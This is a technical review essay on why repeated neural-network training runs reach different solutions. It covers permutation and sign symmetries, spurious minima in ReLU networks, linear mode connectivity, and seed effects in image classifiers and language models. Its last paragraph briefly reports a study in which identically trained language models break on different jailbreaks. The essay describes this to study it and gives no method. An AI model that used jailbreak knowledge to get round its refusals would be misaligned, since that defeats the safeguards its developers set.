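*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same rule for any odd nonlinearity, with the unit's bias changing sign too. A layer's n units can be ordered in n! ways, and each unit has two sign choices, so the layer has n! × 2ⁿ equivalent settings. For ten units that is about 3.7 billion. The counts for separate layers multiply, so three hidden layers of ten tanh units have about 5 × 10²⁸ equivalent settings. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) also multiplies across layers to count orderings. These numbers assume that all the units in a layer differ, since swapping two identical units doesn't produce a new setting.

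A random initialisation usually makes every ordering of the hidden units equally likely, so, as *Git Re-Basin* (2022) points out, only the seed determines which of the equivalent networks a run reaches. Suppose every run of a ten-unit tanh network learns the same function, and every ordering and choice of signs is equally likely. Two runs then have the same weights with probability one in 3.7 billion. We would have to train about 72,000 networks for an even chance that at least two had the same weights.

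A two-weight loss from *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) makes the role of the seed visible:

log(½((w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁w₂ − 2)²) + 1).

Its minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1), with a saddle between them at about (1.44, 1.44). Two equal weights receive equal updates, so gradient flow never crosses the line w₁ = w₂, and whichever weight starts larger ends up as 2. Sorting the weights after training would remove the ambiguity, and Glukhov lists reordering as one remedy for redundant optima.

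Modern architectures also have symmetries of this kind. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists those of the transformer. Its attention heads, which determine how much each part of a text influences the others, can be swapped without changing the model's output. Within a head, the query and key weight matrices affect the result only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse has no effect. The same is true of the value and output matrices. For a head of dimension 64, each pair allows 64² = 4,096 independent directions of change, or 8,192 for the two pairs together.

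Zhao and colleagues also survey results on whether such lists of symmetries are complete. For tanh networks that satisfy certain conditions, Sussmann proved in 1992 that two networks computing the same function can differ only in the order and signs of their units. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries. For example, a unit that computes max(0, ax + c) outputs zero for every input when a = 0 and c is either 0 or −1, but neither reordering nor rescaling turns one setting into the other.

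### Why symmetry conflicts with convexity

Reordering alone is enough to show that the loss of a useful network cannot be convex. Let w be an optimal set of weights, and write πw for the same weights after a reordering π of the n hidden units. Every πw has the same loss as w. If the loss L were convex, the average w̄ of all n! reorderings would satisfy

L(w̄) ≤ (1/n!) Σ L(πw) = L(w),

so w̄ would be optimal too. But in w̄, every hidden unit has the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights, namely the averages over the original units. Identical units act as a single unit with larger outgoing weights. If the loss were convex, a network with n hidden units could therefore never fit its data better than a network with one. With tanh units we can average over the sign changes as well, which sets all the weights to zero.

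Suppose a network has two ReLU units with outgoing weights fixed at 1, and the training inputs 1 and −1 both have the target 1. Incoming weights of 1 and −1 give the function max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, which fits both examples exactly. Swapping the two weights gives the same function. Averaging the two settings makes both incoming weights zero, so the network predicts 0 on both examples. When the two units have the same incoming weight, the network can fit at most one of the examples.

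If identical units do just as well as different ones, symmetry and convexity are compatible. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) considers the loss

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²).

Swapping the two weights doesn't change the loss, which is convex for γ ≥ 0. For γ > 0, its only minimum is w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ). The weights add up, so making them different doesn't lower the loss.

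Symmetry also rules out a unique set of optimal weights for any network that needs different hidden units, without any assumption about convexity. By the reasoning of Van Name's symmetry theorem, reordering the hidden units would leave a unique optimum unchanged, so all the hidden units would be identical. The optimum of such a network can therefore be unique only up to symmetry.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent argument that reordering units is the only source of non-convexity. If so, trained networks would share one convex valley once their units were suitably aligned. This cannot be true of every network, because some have local minima that represent different functions.

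### Depth without nonlinearity

Depth alone does not create such minima. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices, with no nonlinearity in between. In 1989 Baldi and Hornik proved that every local minimum of a two-layer linear network with squared error is global, under some conditions on the data. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks, and Kawaguchi proved it in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016).

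*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) simplifies the proof by showing that every local minimum of the deep model corresponds to a local minimum of the shallow one. In the two-weight model, for example, if either weight is not zero, changing the other moves the product ab in either direction, so a local minimum must have ab = 1, as in the linear model. If both are zero, changing both to a small number ε raises the product to ε² and lowers the loss, so (0, 0) is not a local minimum.

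*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the theorem to every convex, differentiable loss, if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or output layer, whichever is narrower. Under these conditions, if the corresponding linear regression has a unique solution, all deep linear networks that reach a local minimum compute the same function, although their weights can differ widely. The paper also shows that the theorem can fail if the loss is not differentiable.

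Depth makes saddles harder to leave. According to *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), a point with zero gradient in a deep linear network is a global minimum if the product of the matrices has full rank, and a saddle otherwise. For the three-layer loss ½(abc − 1)², all the second derivatives at (0, 0, 0) are zero, so this saddle isn't strict and Lee and colleagues' theorem on escaping saddles doesn't cover it. With a step size of 0.1 and all weights starting at 0.01, the two-layer model takes about 40 steps to bring its weights to 0.5, while the three-layer model takes almost 1,000.

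### One neuron with many minima

Adding a nonlinearity can produce bad minima even without a hidden layer. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth study a neuron that computes a probability the same way logistic regression does but trains on squared error. In one case, the neuron has a single weight and two training examples: input 10 with target 0.55, and input 0.7 with target 0.25. The total squared error has one local minimum at w ≈ 0.013, where it is 0.06, and another at w ≈ −1.57, where it is 0.30. For the input 1, the model at the first minimum predicts 0.50 and the model at the second predicts 0.17.

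The second minimum exists because the neuron's output is bounded. Once w is far enough below zero, the prediction for the input 10 is almost exactly 0. Moving w further hardly changes that example's error, so almost all the change in the loss comes from the other example. Auer and colleagues use this to add minima one at a time. Given a suitable set of examples, adding one with a large enough input creates another minimum near w = 0 without removing the existing ones. With d weights, they use examples that each involve only one weight, so the minima combine into a grid. This gives ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima for n examples, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Ten examples and two weights give 25 minima, and 100 examples and ten weights give 10 billion.

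The construction needs data that no setting of the weights fits exactly. Auer and colleagues prove that if some setting does fit, there are no separate bad minima, because a straight path of zero loss connects every minimum to the exact fit. With the logarithmic loss of logistic regression, the same neuron's objective is convex for every dataset, and the two-example problem has only one minimum, at w ≈ 0.013. The number of parameters is the same in both cases, so the difference between one minimum and exponentially many comes from the combination of loss and nonlinearity.

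### ReLU networks that miss an exact solution

Networks with hidden units can have spurious local minima even when an exact solution exists. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) train a network to imitate another of the same kind. The target network adds up the outputs of k ReLU units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The student network has n ReLU units. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the expected squared error over that distribution, so there is no noise and no shortage of data. When n = k, copying the target's weight vectors in any order gives zero loss.

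Safran and Shamir nevertheless prove that the loss has spurious local minima for every k from 6 to 20. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a point with a loss well above zero. They then used a computer to bound the gradient, the curvature and the third derivatives there without rounding errors. A true local minimum must lie very close to a point where the gradient is tiny, the loss curves upward in every direction, and the curvature cannot change quickly.

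The smallest example has six units. Five of them nearly copy one target unit each, with about 0.99 of their weight in the right direction. The sixth should copy the remaining target unit but points largely the opposite way, with a weight of −0.60 in that target unit's direction. Each of the other five compensates with a weight of 0.31 in the same direction. The student can miss any one of the six target units, so there are six such solutions with the same loss, 0.025, but different predictions. Swapping the target directions is a symmetry of the objective but not a parameter symmetry.

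Safran and Shamir then measured how often training gets stuck, using 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes. The table shows some of the results.

| Units in the target (k) | Runs stuck with k units | Runs stuck with k + 1 units |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With 20 units in both networks, 94% of runs got stuck. Pseudodeterminism fades gradually as k increases. Every run that doesn't get stuck computes the target function, so at k = 6, where 99.7% of runs reach the target, two runs agree with probability at least 0.997², or about 99%. The share of runs that reach the target is 78% at k = 9, above the two-thirds threshold in the Gat–Goldwasser definition, and 65% at k = 10, just below it.

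### What extra units change

The last column shows that one extra unit helps a lot, although the benefit fades as k grows. With two extra units, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima among student networks of up to 20 units, but they did not prove that none exist. They cite earlier proofs that, for a finite dataset, a network that is large enough relative to the data has no spurious minima.

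Extra units can also connect good solutions to one another. Zhao and colleagues report a theorem that adding one unit per layer joins all the reordered copies of a minimal tanh network into a single connected set. The extra unit acts like the empty square in a sliding-tile puzzle. Suppose a network has three units but needs only two, with the first computing A and the second computing B. The third has an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weights can change to match the first unit's without affecting the output. We can then gradually move the first unit's outgoing weight to the third, because the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. The first unit is now free to take over B from the second, which can then take over A from the third. A and B have changed places without changing the loss at any point.

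*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* treats such changes as a separate class of symmetries because they require redundant units. All the networks in the connected set compute the same function, but their weights can vary continuously instead of only switching between separate orderings of the units.

If the data are limited, extra freedom also produces networks that fit equally well and compute different functions. A single ReLU unit with a bias is enough for this. Let the inputs 0 and 1 have the targets 0 and 1. For every s from 0 up to but not including 1, the function

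max(0, (x − s)/(1 − s))

fits both examples exactly. With s = 0 it predicts 0.5 for the input 0.5, and with s = 0.5 it predicts 0. Every one of these solutions is a global minimum, so a theorem that rules out spurious minima says nothing about which one training returns. In the experiments of Safran and Shamir this problem doesn't arise, because the loss covers every possible input. For a real dataset, adding units can remove the bad minima and still leave many models that disagree on unseen examples.

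### Which minimum a run reaches

The boundaries between basins can be far more complicated than the minima. Hofmann studies the loss ¼(x² − 1)², which is half the loss of the two-weight model when a = b = x. Under gradient flow, every run from a positive x ends at 1, and every run from a negative x ends at −1. With gradient descent at a step size of 0.5, a run from 1.5 still ends at 1, but a run from 2 reaches −1 in one step. Runs that start between 1.73 and 2.15 all end at −1, and those that start between 2.15 and 2.22 end at 1. The bands keep alternating up to 2.24, each about a sixth as wide as the one before. Runs that start beyond 2.24 diverge.

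*Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) argues that in deep networks, starting points that lead to different solutions can be mixed throughout a basin, so that any start leading to one solution has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. The paper derives conditions for this from chaotic training and from the symmetric subspaces in which units are identical. If so, specifying the initial weights to many more decimal places would hardly improve a prediction of the result. In experiments on real networks, *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly changing one weight at the start of training was enough to send otherwise identical runs to different minima.

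### Is uniqueness fragile?

Van Name says that pseudodeterminism becomes fragile as objectives become more sophisticated. If "fragile" means that a tiny change to the objective destroys a unique optimum, then this is not true in general. Consider

(x² − 1)² + εx.

The function's slope is 4x³ − 4x + ε. Between its two turning points, 4x³ − 4x falls from 1.54 to −1.54, so the function has two minima when |ε| is below about 1.54 and one when |ε| is larger. With ε = 2, the only minimum is at x ≈ −1.19. The function still isn't convex, since its curvature at x = 0 is −4, but ε can change by up to 0.46 without creating a second minimum. The minimum therefore stays unique under small changes, as it does for a convex loss. At ε = 1.55 it would not, because reducing ε by 0.02 creates a second minimum.

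Having several minima can be equally stable. Starting from ε = 0, changing ε by less than 1.54 removes neither minimum. Safran and Shamir use this kind of stability to extend their theorem. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length, so a random target network gives nearly the same loss as the ideal one. Their spurious minima curve upward in every direction, so they survive this small difference, and nearly all target networks of these sizes have them. A flat set of minima, by contrast, is easy to destroy. Even a tiny amount of weight decay replaces the hyperbola ab = 1 with two points.

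Non-convex training lacks the general guarantee that ridge regression has. The proof for ridge regression covers every dataset because sums of convex functions are convex, but a composition of convex functions may not be. For example, z = x² and (z − 1)² are both convex, but substituting the first into the second gives (x² − 1)², which has two minima. Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a proof for one layer does not carry over to two.

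Without convexity, adding the losses of separate examples can also create new minima. The loss w²/(1 + w²) has a single minimum, at zero. Suppose a second example has the same loss shifted right by c, so its minimum is at w = c. The sum has one minimum, halfway between 0 and c, if c is less than about 1.15, and two minima if c is larger. Someone who has verified uniqueness on one dataset would therefore have to verify it again after adding an example.

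This supports a narrower version of Van Name's claim. A particular network may have a single optimum, up to symmetry, with a comfortable margin against small changes. But that margin depends on the architecture, the loss and the data, so each new combination needs its own proof or experiments.

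## How far repeated runs diverge, from one hidden unit to image classifiers

Snapp and Shamir tested how much a single hidden unit affects the agreement between runs. They generated artificial examples with 32 features, each present or absent. Every feature has a fixed weight, and the total weight of the features present determines the probability that the label is positive. Logistic regression is therefore the right model for these data. Its loss has a single minimum because the labels are random, which makes the classes overlap.

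Snapp and Shamir trained 16 pairs of models in each experiment. Both models in a pair saw the same 2²⁶ examples (about 67 million) once, in mini-batches of 32. They started from either the same or different weights, and each received the examples in its own order, shuffled within a window. The windows ranged from one mini-batch, where reordering affects only the rounding, to half the data.

The prediction difference in these experiments is the average gap between the two models' probabilities on new examples, divided by the true probability. If the prediction difference is 0.01 and the true probability is 20%, the two predictions typically differ by 0.2 percentage points.

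### From a linear model to one hidden unit

With one hidden unit, no nonlinearity, the same start and the shortest window, predictions differed by about 10⁻⁷ between runs. Different starts raised the difference to about 10⁻⁴. With a ReLU hidden unit and different starts, it was about 10⁻² and stayed at that level with more shuffling.

Some pairs of models without a nonlinearity ended with weights of opposite signs, which Snapp and Shamir never saw when both models started from the same weights. They attribute the larger prediction difference of 10⁻⁴ to there being two solutions, but it more likely comes from runs that had not fully converged. Reversing the signs of the weights into and out of a linear hidden unit doesn't change the model's predictions. The model can produce only the functions that logistic regression can, and by the theorem on deep linear networks with convex losses, all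 its local minima give the same predictions.

With a ReLU, the two signs of the unit's outgoing weight are no longer equivalent. A positive weight means the unit can only raise the predicted probability above a baseline, and a negative weight means it can only lower it. Two runs that end with different signs therefore generally learn different functions.

In larger ReLU networks, with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, rounding differences alone led the two models to very different weights even when they started from the same ones. Some runs got stuck and learned nothing. Without the nonlinearity, the two models' predictions differed by only about 10⁻⁶ under the same conditions.

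Heavy shuffling also made the predictions of paired linear models differ more, but their weights still almost matched, and their predictions came closer together as they trained on more examples. More examples reduced the difference much less for networks with hidden units. Snapp and Shamir conclude that the linear models differed because training stopped while they were still approaching one optimum from different directions, whereas the networks had more ways to differ.

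For a given type of model, neither the starting weights nor the shuffling visibly affected the average loss, so someone who checked only the loss would have missed the divergence. In a further experiment, the true probability depended on products of features. The prediction differences followed much the same pattern as before, but the linear model now predicted very poorly, so its reproducibility is of little use on such data.

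### One changed bit in an image classifier

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found a similar contrast on real images. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. They fixed every source of randomness, then changed one starting weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, which could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

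One comparison used a ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier in which blocks of layers add corrections to their input. After three passes over the training data, one of the two networks classified 30.85% of test images correctly and the other 41.27%. Both reached about 90% by the end of training. The table shows how often pairs of trained models disagreed about a test image, for the single-bit change and for runs that varied every source of randomness.

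| Model and data | One bit changed | Everything varied |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| One hidden layer, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 20.6% | 20.7% |

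The linear models behaved as the theory of convex losses predicts. A suitable gradient step on a smooth convex loss never moves two runs further apart, so a tiny initial gap stays tiny. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.5%. The 5.5% in the last column probably reflects noise from mini-batches and random changes to the images, which keep the weights from settling exactly at the minimum.

One hidden layer was enough to make the runs unstable, but adding more layers did not consistently make them disagree more. ResNet-18 runs disagreed far less than runs of the fully connected network with one hidden layer. Widening ResNet-14 from one-eighth to eight times its normal width reduced disagreement from 40.8% to 3.8%. If we measure sophistication by size, these results contradict Van Name's rule for models with a hidden layer. Summers and Dinneen caution that wider networks are also more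 accurate, so width itself may not be the cause.

### Copying a network partway through training

In 2025, Kwok and colleagues studied when during training this sensitivity occurs. Their main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and had four steps:

1. Train a network for a chosen number of steps.
2. Copy it and slightly perturb the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same batches, the same random changes to the images and deterministic arithmetic.
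4. Measure the loss barrier between the two trained networks.

Without a perturbation, the two networks ended up exactly identical, so the perturbation alone caused any difference between them. The loss barrier between weights w and w′ is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′).

Kwok and colleagues estimated the barrier from 11 evenly spaced values of α. The barrier is always zero for a convex loss, but for the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², it is ½ between the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

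Perturbing the starting weights by 0.01% of their overall size produced large barriers, and so did perturbing a single weight. The same perturbations had much less effect after 0.5% of training (125 of 25,000 steps). Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the weights' initial overall size produced a barrier. Training a wider, shallower network and raising the step size more gradually each reduced the early sensitivity, but even together they did not eliminate it.

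Summers and Dinneen did not find such a short sensitive period. When they trained ResNet-14 identically for the first 50 of 500 passes over the data and then let the randomness vary, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the randomness varied from the start. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen kept the randomness different for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one small change and then kept everything the same. They also measured different things, and two networks with no barrier between them can still classify individual images differently.

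Kwok and colleagues call the early sensitivity a butterfly effect, by analogy with chaotic systems, where small gaps in starting conditions typically grow exponentially at first. Gaps also grow this way when gradient descent leaves a saddle. But neither the distance between the networks nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and Kwok and colleagues leave open what determines how fast they grow.

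### Are the runs reordered copies of one network?

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, a pair of ReLU units can compute |x| in either order, but the network halfway between the two orderings outputs zero for every input. Swapping the units of one network before interpolating removes the barrier.

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2022), Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that there is generally no barrier between two solutions found by stochastic gradient descent once the hidden units are suitably reordered. The formal version in *REPAIR* (2022) applies only to sufficiently wide networks and to a set of solutions that training reaches with high probability.

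To test the conjecture, we need to find a good ordering among an astronomical number of them. *Git Re-Basin* introduced three methods. The first matches units that respond similarly to the training data. The second compares only the weights, reordering one layer at a time to make them as similar as possible. It usually takes seconds to minutes. The third searches for the ordering that gives the lowest loss halfway between the two networks, which works best but takes much more computation.

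With these methods, *Git Re-Basin* reported the first pair of independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with no barrier between them. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier but did not remove it. *Git Re-Basin* also constructed solutions that no reordering connects, although not by ordinary training. Whether the conjecture holds therefore depends on which solutions training finds, as well as on the architecture.

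Other evidence is mixed. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found that convolutional networks kept a notable barrier after reordering, and that training with large step sizes seemed to reach a genuinely diverse set of solutions. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, a later theoretical paper by Zhan, Li and Wu, shows that even in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the barrier that remains after reordering follows a double descent as the network widens, falling, rising and then falling again.

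Sharma and colleagues point out that the conjecture has weaker and stronger versions. If we reorder networks B and C so that neither has a barrier with A, there may still be a barrier between B and C. The strong version, in which all runs lie in one convex valley, requires orderings that work for every pair at once. Sharma and colleagues found evidence for an intermediate claim, that a single reordering can connect two networks at matching points throughout their training. They conjecture that the strong version holds for wide enough networks.

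Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to their diverged copies, but it did not lower the barriers at all. They argue that the copies had learned different functions. Pairs of networks whose internal activity differed more tended to have higher barriers. Averaging the outputs of two networks also improved accuracy more when their activity differed more, which would not happen if they computed the same function. Kwok and colleagues cannot rule out that a better matching method would find a suitable ordering, though they consider it unlikely. The result also does not refute the conjecture, which may require wider networks than theirs.

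Even if the conjecture is true, it would not make training pseudodeterministic. In the two-weight regression without a penalty, the solutions (1, 1) and (3, −1) have no barrier between them but give different predictions on new inputs. We have to compare the predictions of two runs to find out whether they produced the same function.

### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and compared the predictions. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. For a regularised linear model, the standard deviation was below 0.01 points.

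Jordan split the test images into two halves to check whether the highest-scoring networks were really better. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average run on the other half by only 0.02 points. These runs had scored well on particular images by chance and were hardly better classifiers overall.

Jordan explains this by showing that errors on different images are almost independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, both would happen in 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of runs. The actual figure was 21.83%.

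If errors on all 10,000 images were independent, the standard deviation of the accuracy would be 0.145 points, almost the 0.149 that Jordan measured. The small excess comes from runs that do better or worse on many images at once. Jordan uses it to estimate that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. For networks trained for 4 passes over the data instead of 64, the estimate is 0.52 points.

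The amount of disagreement between runs follows from a property called class-wise calibration. If 30% of runs classify each image in some group as a cat, then 30% of the images in that group really are cats. For two classes, A and B, consider the images that a fraction q of runs put in class A. Two runs disagree on such an image with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If a fraction q of these images belong to class A, then the probability that a run predicts A and the true class is B is q(1 − q), and the probability of the reverse error is the same. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). Jordan credits Jiang and colleagues with the theorem that calibration makes the disagreement rate equal the error rate for any number of classes.

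By this rule, two of Jordan's networks should disagree on about 560 of the 10,000 test images, although the number they get right typically differs by only about 20. The rule also fits the CIFAR-10 results of Summers and Dinneen. Their ResNet-10 had an error rate of 13.9%, and pairs of runs disagreed on 13.6% of images. The corresponding figures were 10.0% and 10.7% for ResNet-14, and 5.1% and 4.8% for ResNet-18. The rule fits ImageNet less well. The error rate there was 28.1% but the disagreement was 20.7%, so runs share more of their mistakes than calibration would imply.

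A procedure that always returns the same classifier can't be calibrated in this sense unless the classifier is perfect. If all runs agree on every image, q is always 0 or 1, and calibration then requires every prediction to be correct. Pseudodeterminism would therefore prevent us from using disagreement between runs to help identify the images an imperfect classifier is likely to get wrong.

### Rounding differences and small groups

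Runs with the same seed still disagree if the hardware adds numbers in a varying order. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured the effects of seeds and hardware separately by training a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Two runs disagreed on 14.89% of test images when only the seeds varied, and on 14.68% when the seeds were fixed and only the hardware and software introduced noise. Average accuracy was 76.6% in both cases.

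Zhuang and colleagues also trained a small network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in a single batch. They changed only the order of the images between runs, so the gradients were mathematically identical. The trained networks still made different predictions because of rounding. Van Name's suggestion of using all the data for each update would remove mini-batch noise, but it would not be enough to make repeated runs of such sensitive networks agree.

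Accuracy varied much more between runs on small groups of images than on the whole test set. The standard deviation of accuracy for a single class was up to 4 times the overall figure on CIFAR-10 and up to 23 times on CIFAR-100. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy varied 3.3 times as much for older people as it did overall, and the false-negative rate varied 4.6 times as much for men. Zhuang and colleagues connect this to how few positive examples these groups had. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 positive training examples were men.

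We should expect some of this variation because the groups are smaller samples. If errors are independent and equally variable across images, the standard deviation for a group is inversely proportional to the square root of its share of the test images. This gives a factor of 3.2 for one of ten classes and 10 for one of a hundred. If the celebrity test set has the same proportions as the training set, the factors are 4.2 for the false-negative rate among men and 2.1 for accuracy among older people. Sample size could account for most of the result for men, but less of the results for older people and CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because Zhuang and colleagues used ten runs per condition, so each standard deviation is uncertain by about a quarter.

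Jordan's correction for sample size shows that runs can differ in real quality when the test data are unlike the training data. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Among 50 runs, the best and worst on sketches will differ by more than a percentage point on average, although their accuracies on photographs are almost the same.

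## What changes between runs of the same language model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to predict a large collection of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In any context, the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the tokens that follow. Two runs that reached this minimum would make identical predictions on ordinary text, however different their weights.

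Real runs only come close to the lowest possible loss. If a model's loss exceeds that minimum by ε, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that moving at most √(ε/2) of its probability between tokens, on average, would make its predictions correct. For ε = 0.02, that is 10%, so the predictions of two such runs differ by at most 20% on average. Runs with lower loss must therefore agree more closely. But the bound is an average over text like the training data, so it allows large differences in rare contexts and does not cover unfamiliar inputs.

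### Fifty runs of one recipe

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 language models to find out how much the seed matters. Together with five existing models, these give ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run took 143,000 steps on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the initial weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

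At each model size, almost all seeds reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy followed much the same course in each run, starting to rise after about 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical and semantic information from the models' internal activity. The probes' scores depended on model size but hardly on the seed, so runs of the same size contained similar amounts of linguistic information. The runs may still have stored it in different features, which the scores can't rule out because each model had its own probes.

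Individual answers were less repeatable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ,

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c),

where a is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. From about step 10,000 until the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. If the models choose each of four options equally often, c is 0.25, so they agree on 62.5% of questions. Agreement had been higher, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when accuracy had barely begun to improve. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models were all favouring the same wrong answers at that point.

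Two of the 50 runs failed: seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model had loss spikes during training and unusually low final accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that their final predictions also differed much more from those of the other seeds. Two failures in the ten runs of that size are compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%. The rule for finding outliers flags a run that is more than two standard deviations from the average of its ten, so it would miss three equally bad runs, which would raise the standard deviation so much that each would be only 1.5 away.

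Problems were visible in the weights long before the scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics such as the size and variance of its weights, then used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped one and later returned to an earlier one. The number of checkpoints in each state predicted the final accuracy of the 410-million-parameter runs almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, because the prediction relies on about five coefficients fitted to ten runs, two of which lie far from the rest. It was also reliable only when it used at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

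### Closer to the text but further from each other

A benchmark records only one choice per question. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared all the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias runs at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities, so it measures sameness of function on the text tested. If one model gives two tokens 80% and 20%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.09. Averaged over contexts, it went through four phases.

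| Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | The overall frequency of each token, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that depend on the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Tokens that depend increasingly on distant context | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

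The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs moved closer to the same target but further from each other. This can happen if they learn different things first. Suppose token A always follows one context and token B always follows another, and two runs start by giving each token a probability of 50% in both contexts. One run then learns to give A 90% in the first context, while the other learns to give B 90% in the second. Each run's average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40, but the average divergence between the runs rises from zero to 0.44.

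Runs of the larger models slowly converged again, as we would expect if a lower loss limits how much they can disagree. Runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues also found that runs agreed more on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than at initialisation. Rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, so training does less to correct disagreements about them.

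These results come from only 4,662 tokens of English text. The five seeds include seed 3, one of the two outliers, so the average for the largest model probably understates how closely its ordinary runs agree.

### Traces of the seed

*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that language models' text loses most traces of the seed with enough training on the same data. The paper trains classifiers to identify which model wrote a passage, using models that differ only in their initial weights or only in the order of their training data. It follows these models from 10 billion to one trillion training tokens.

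A randomly initialised transformer already prefers some tokens to others, and these preferences depend on the seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses them as a fingerprint, called a SeedPrint, that remains detectable throughout later training. The method feeds sequences of random vectors to two models and finds the dimensions that are prominent in both models' final internal representations. It uses these dimensions as a proxy for the ones that the initialisation made prominent, which it cannot observe directly when only the trained models are available.

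The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Training keeps correcting a model's predictions on ordinary text, but it never includes random vectors. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions on ordinary text and still respond differently to other inputs.

### Behaviour after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that refusal patterns correlate at 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run and at 0.811 between models pretrained with different seeds. They also found that rerunning the same seed on GPUs produces models that are hardly more alike than models from different seeds.

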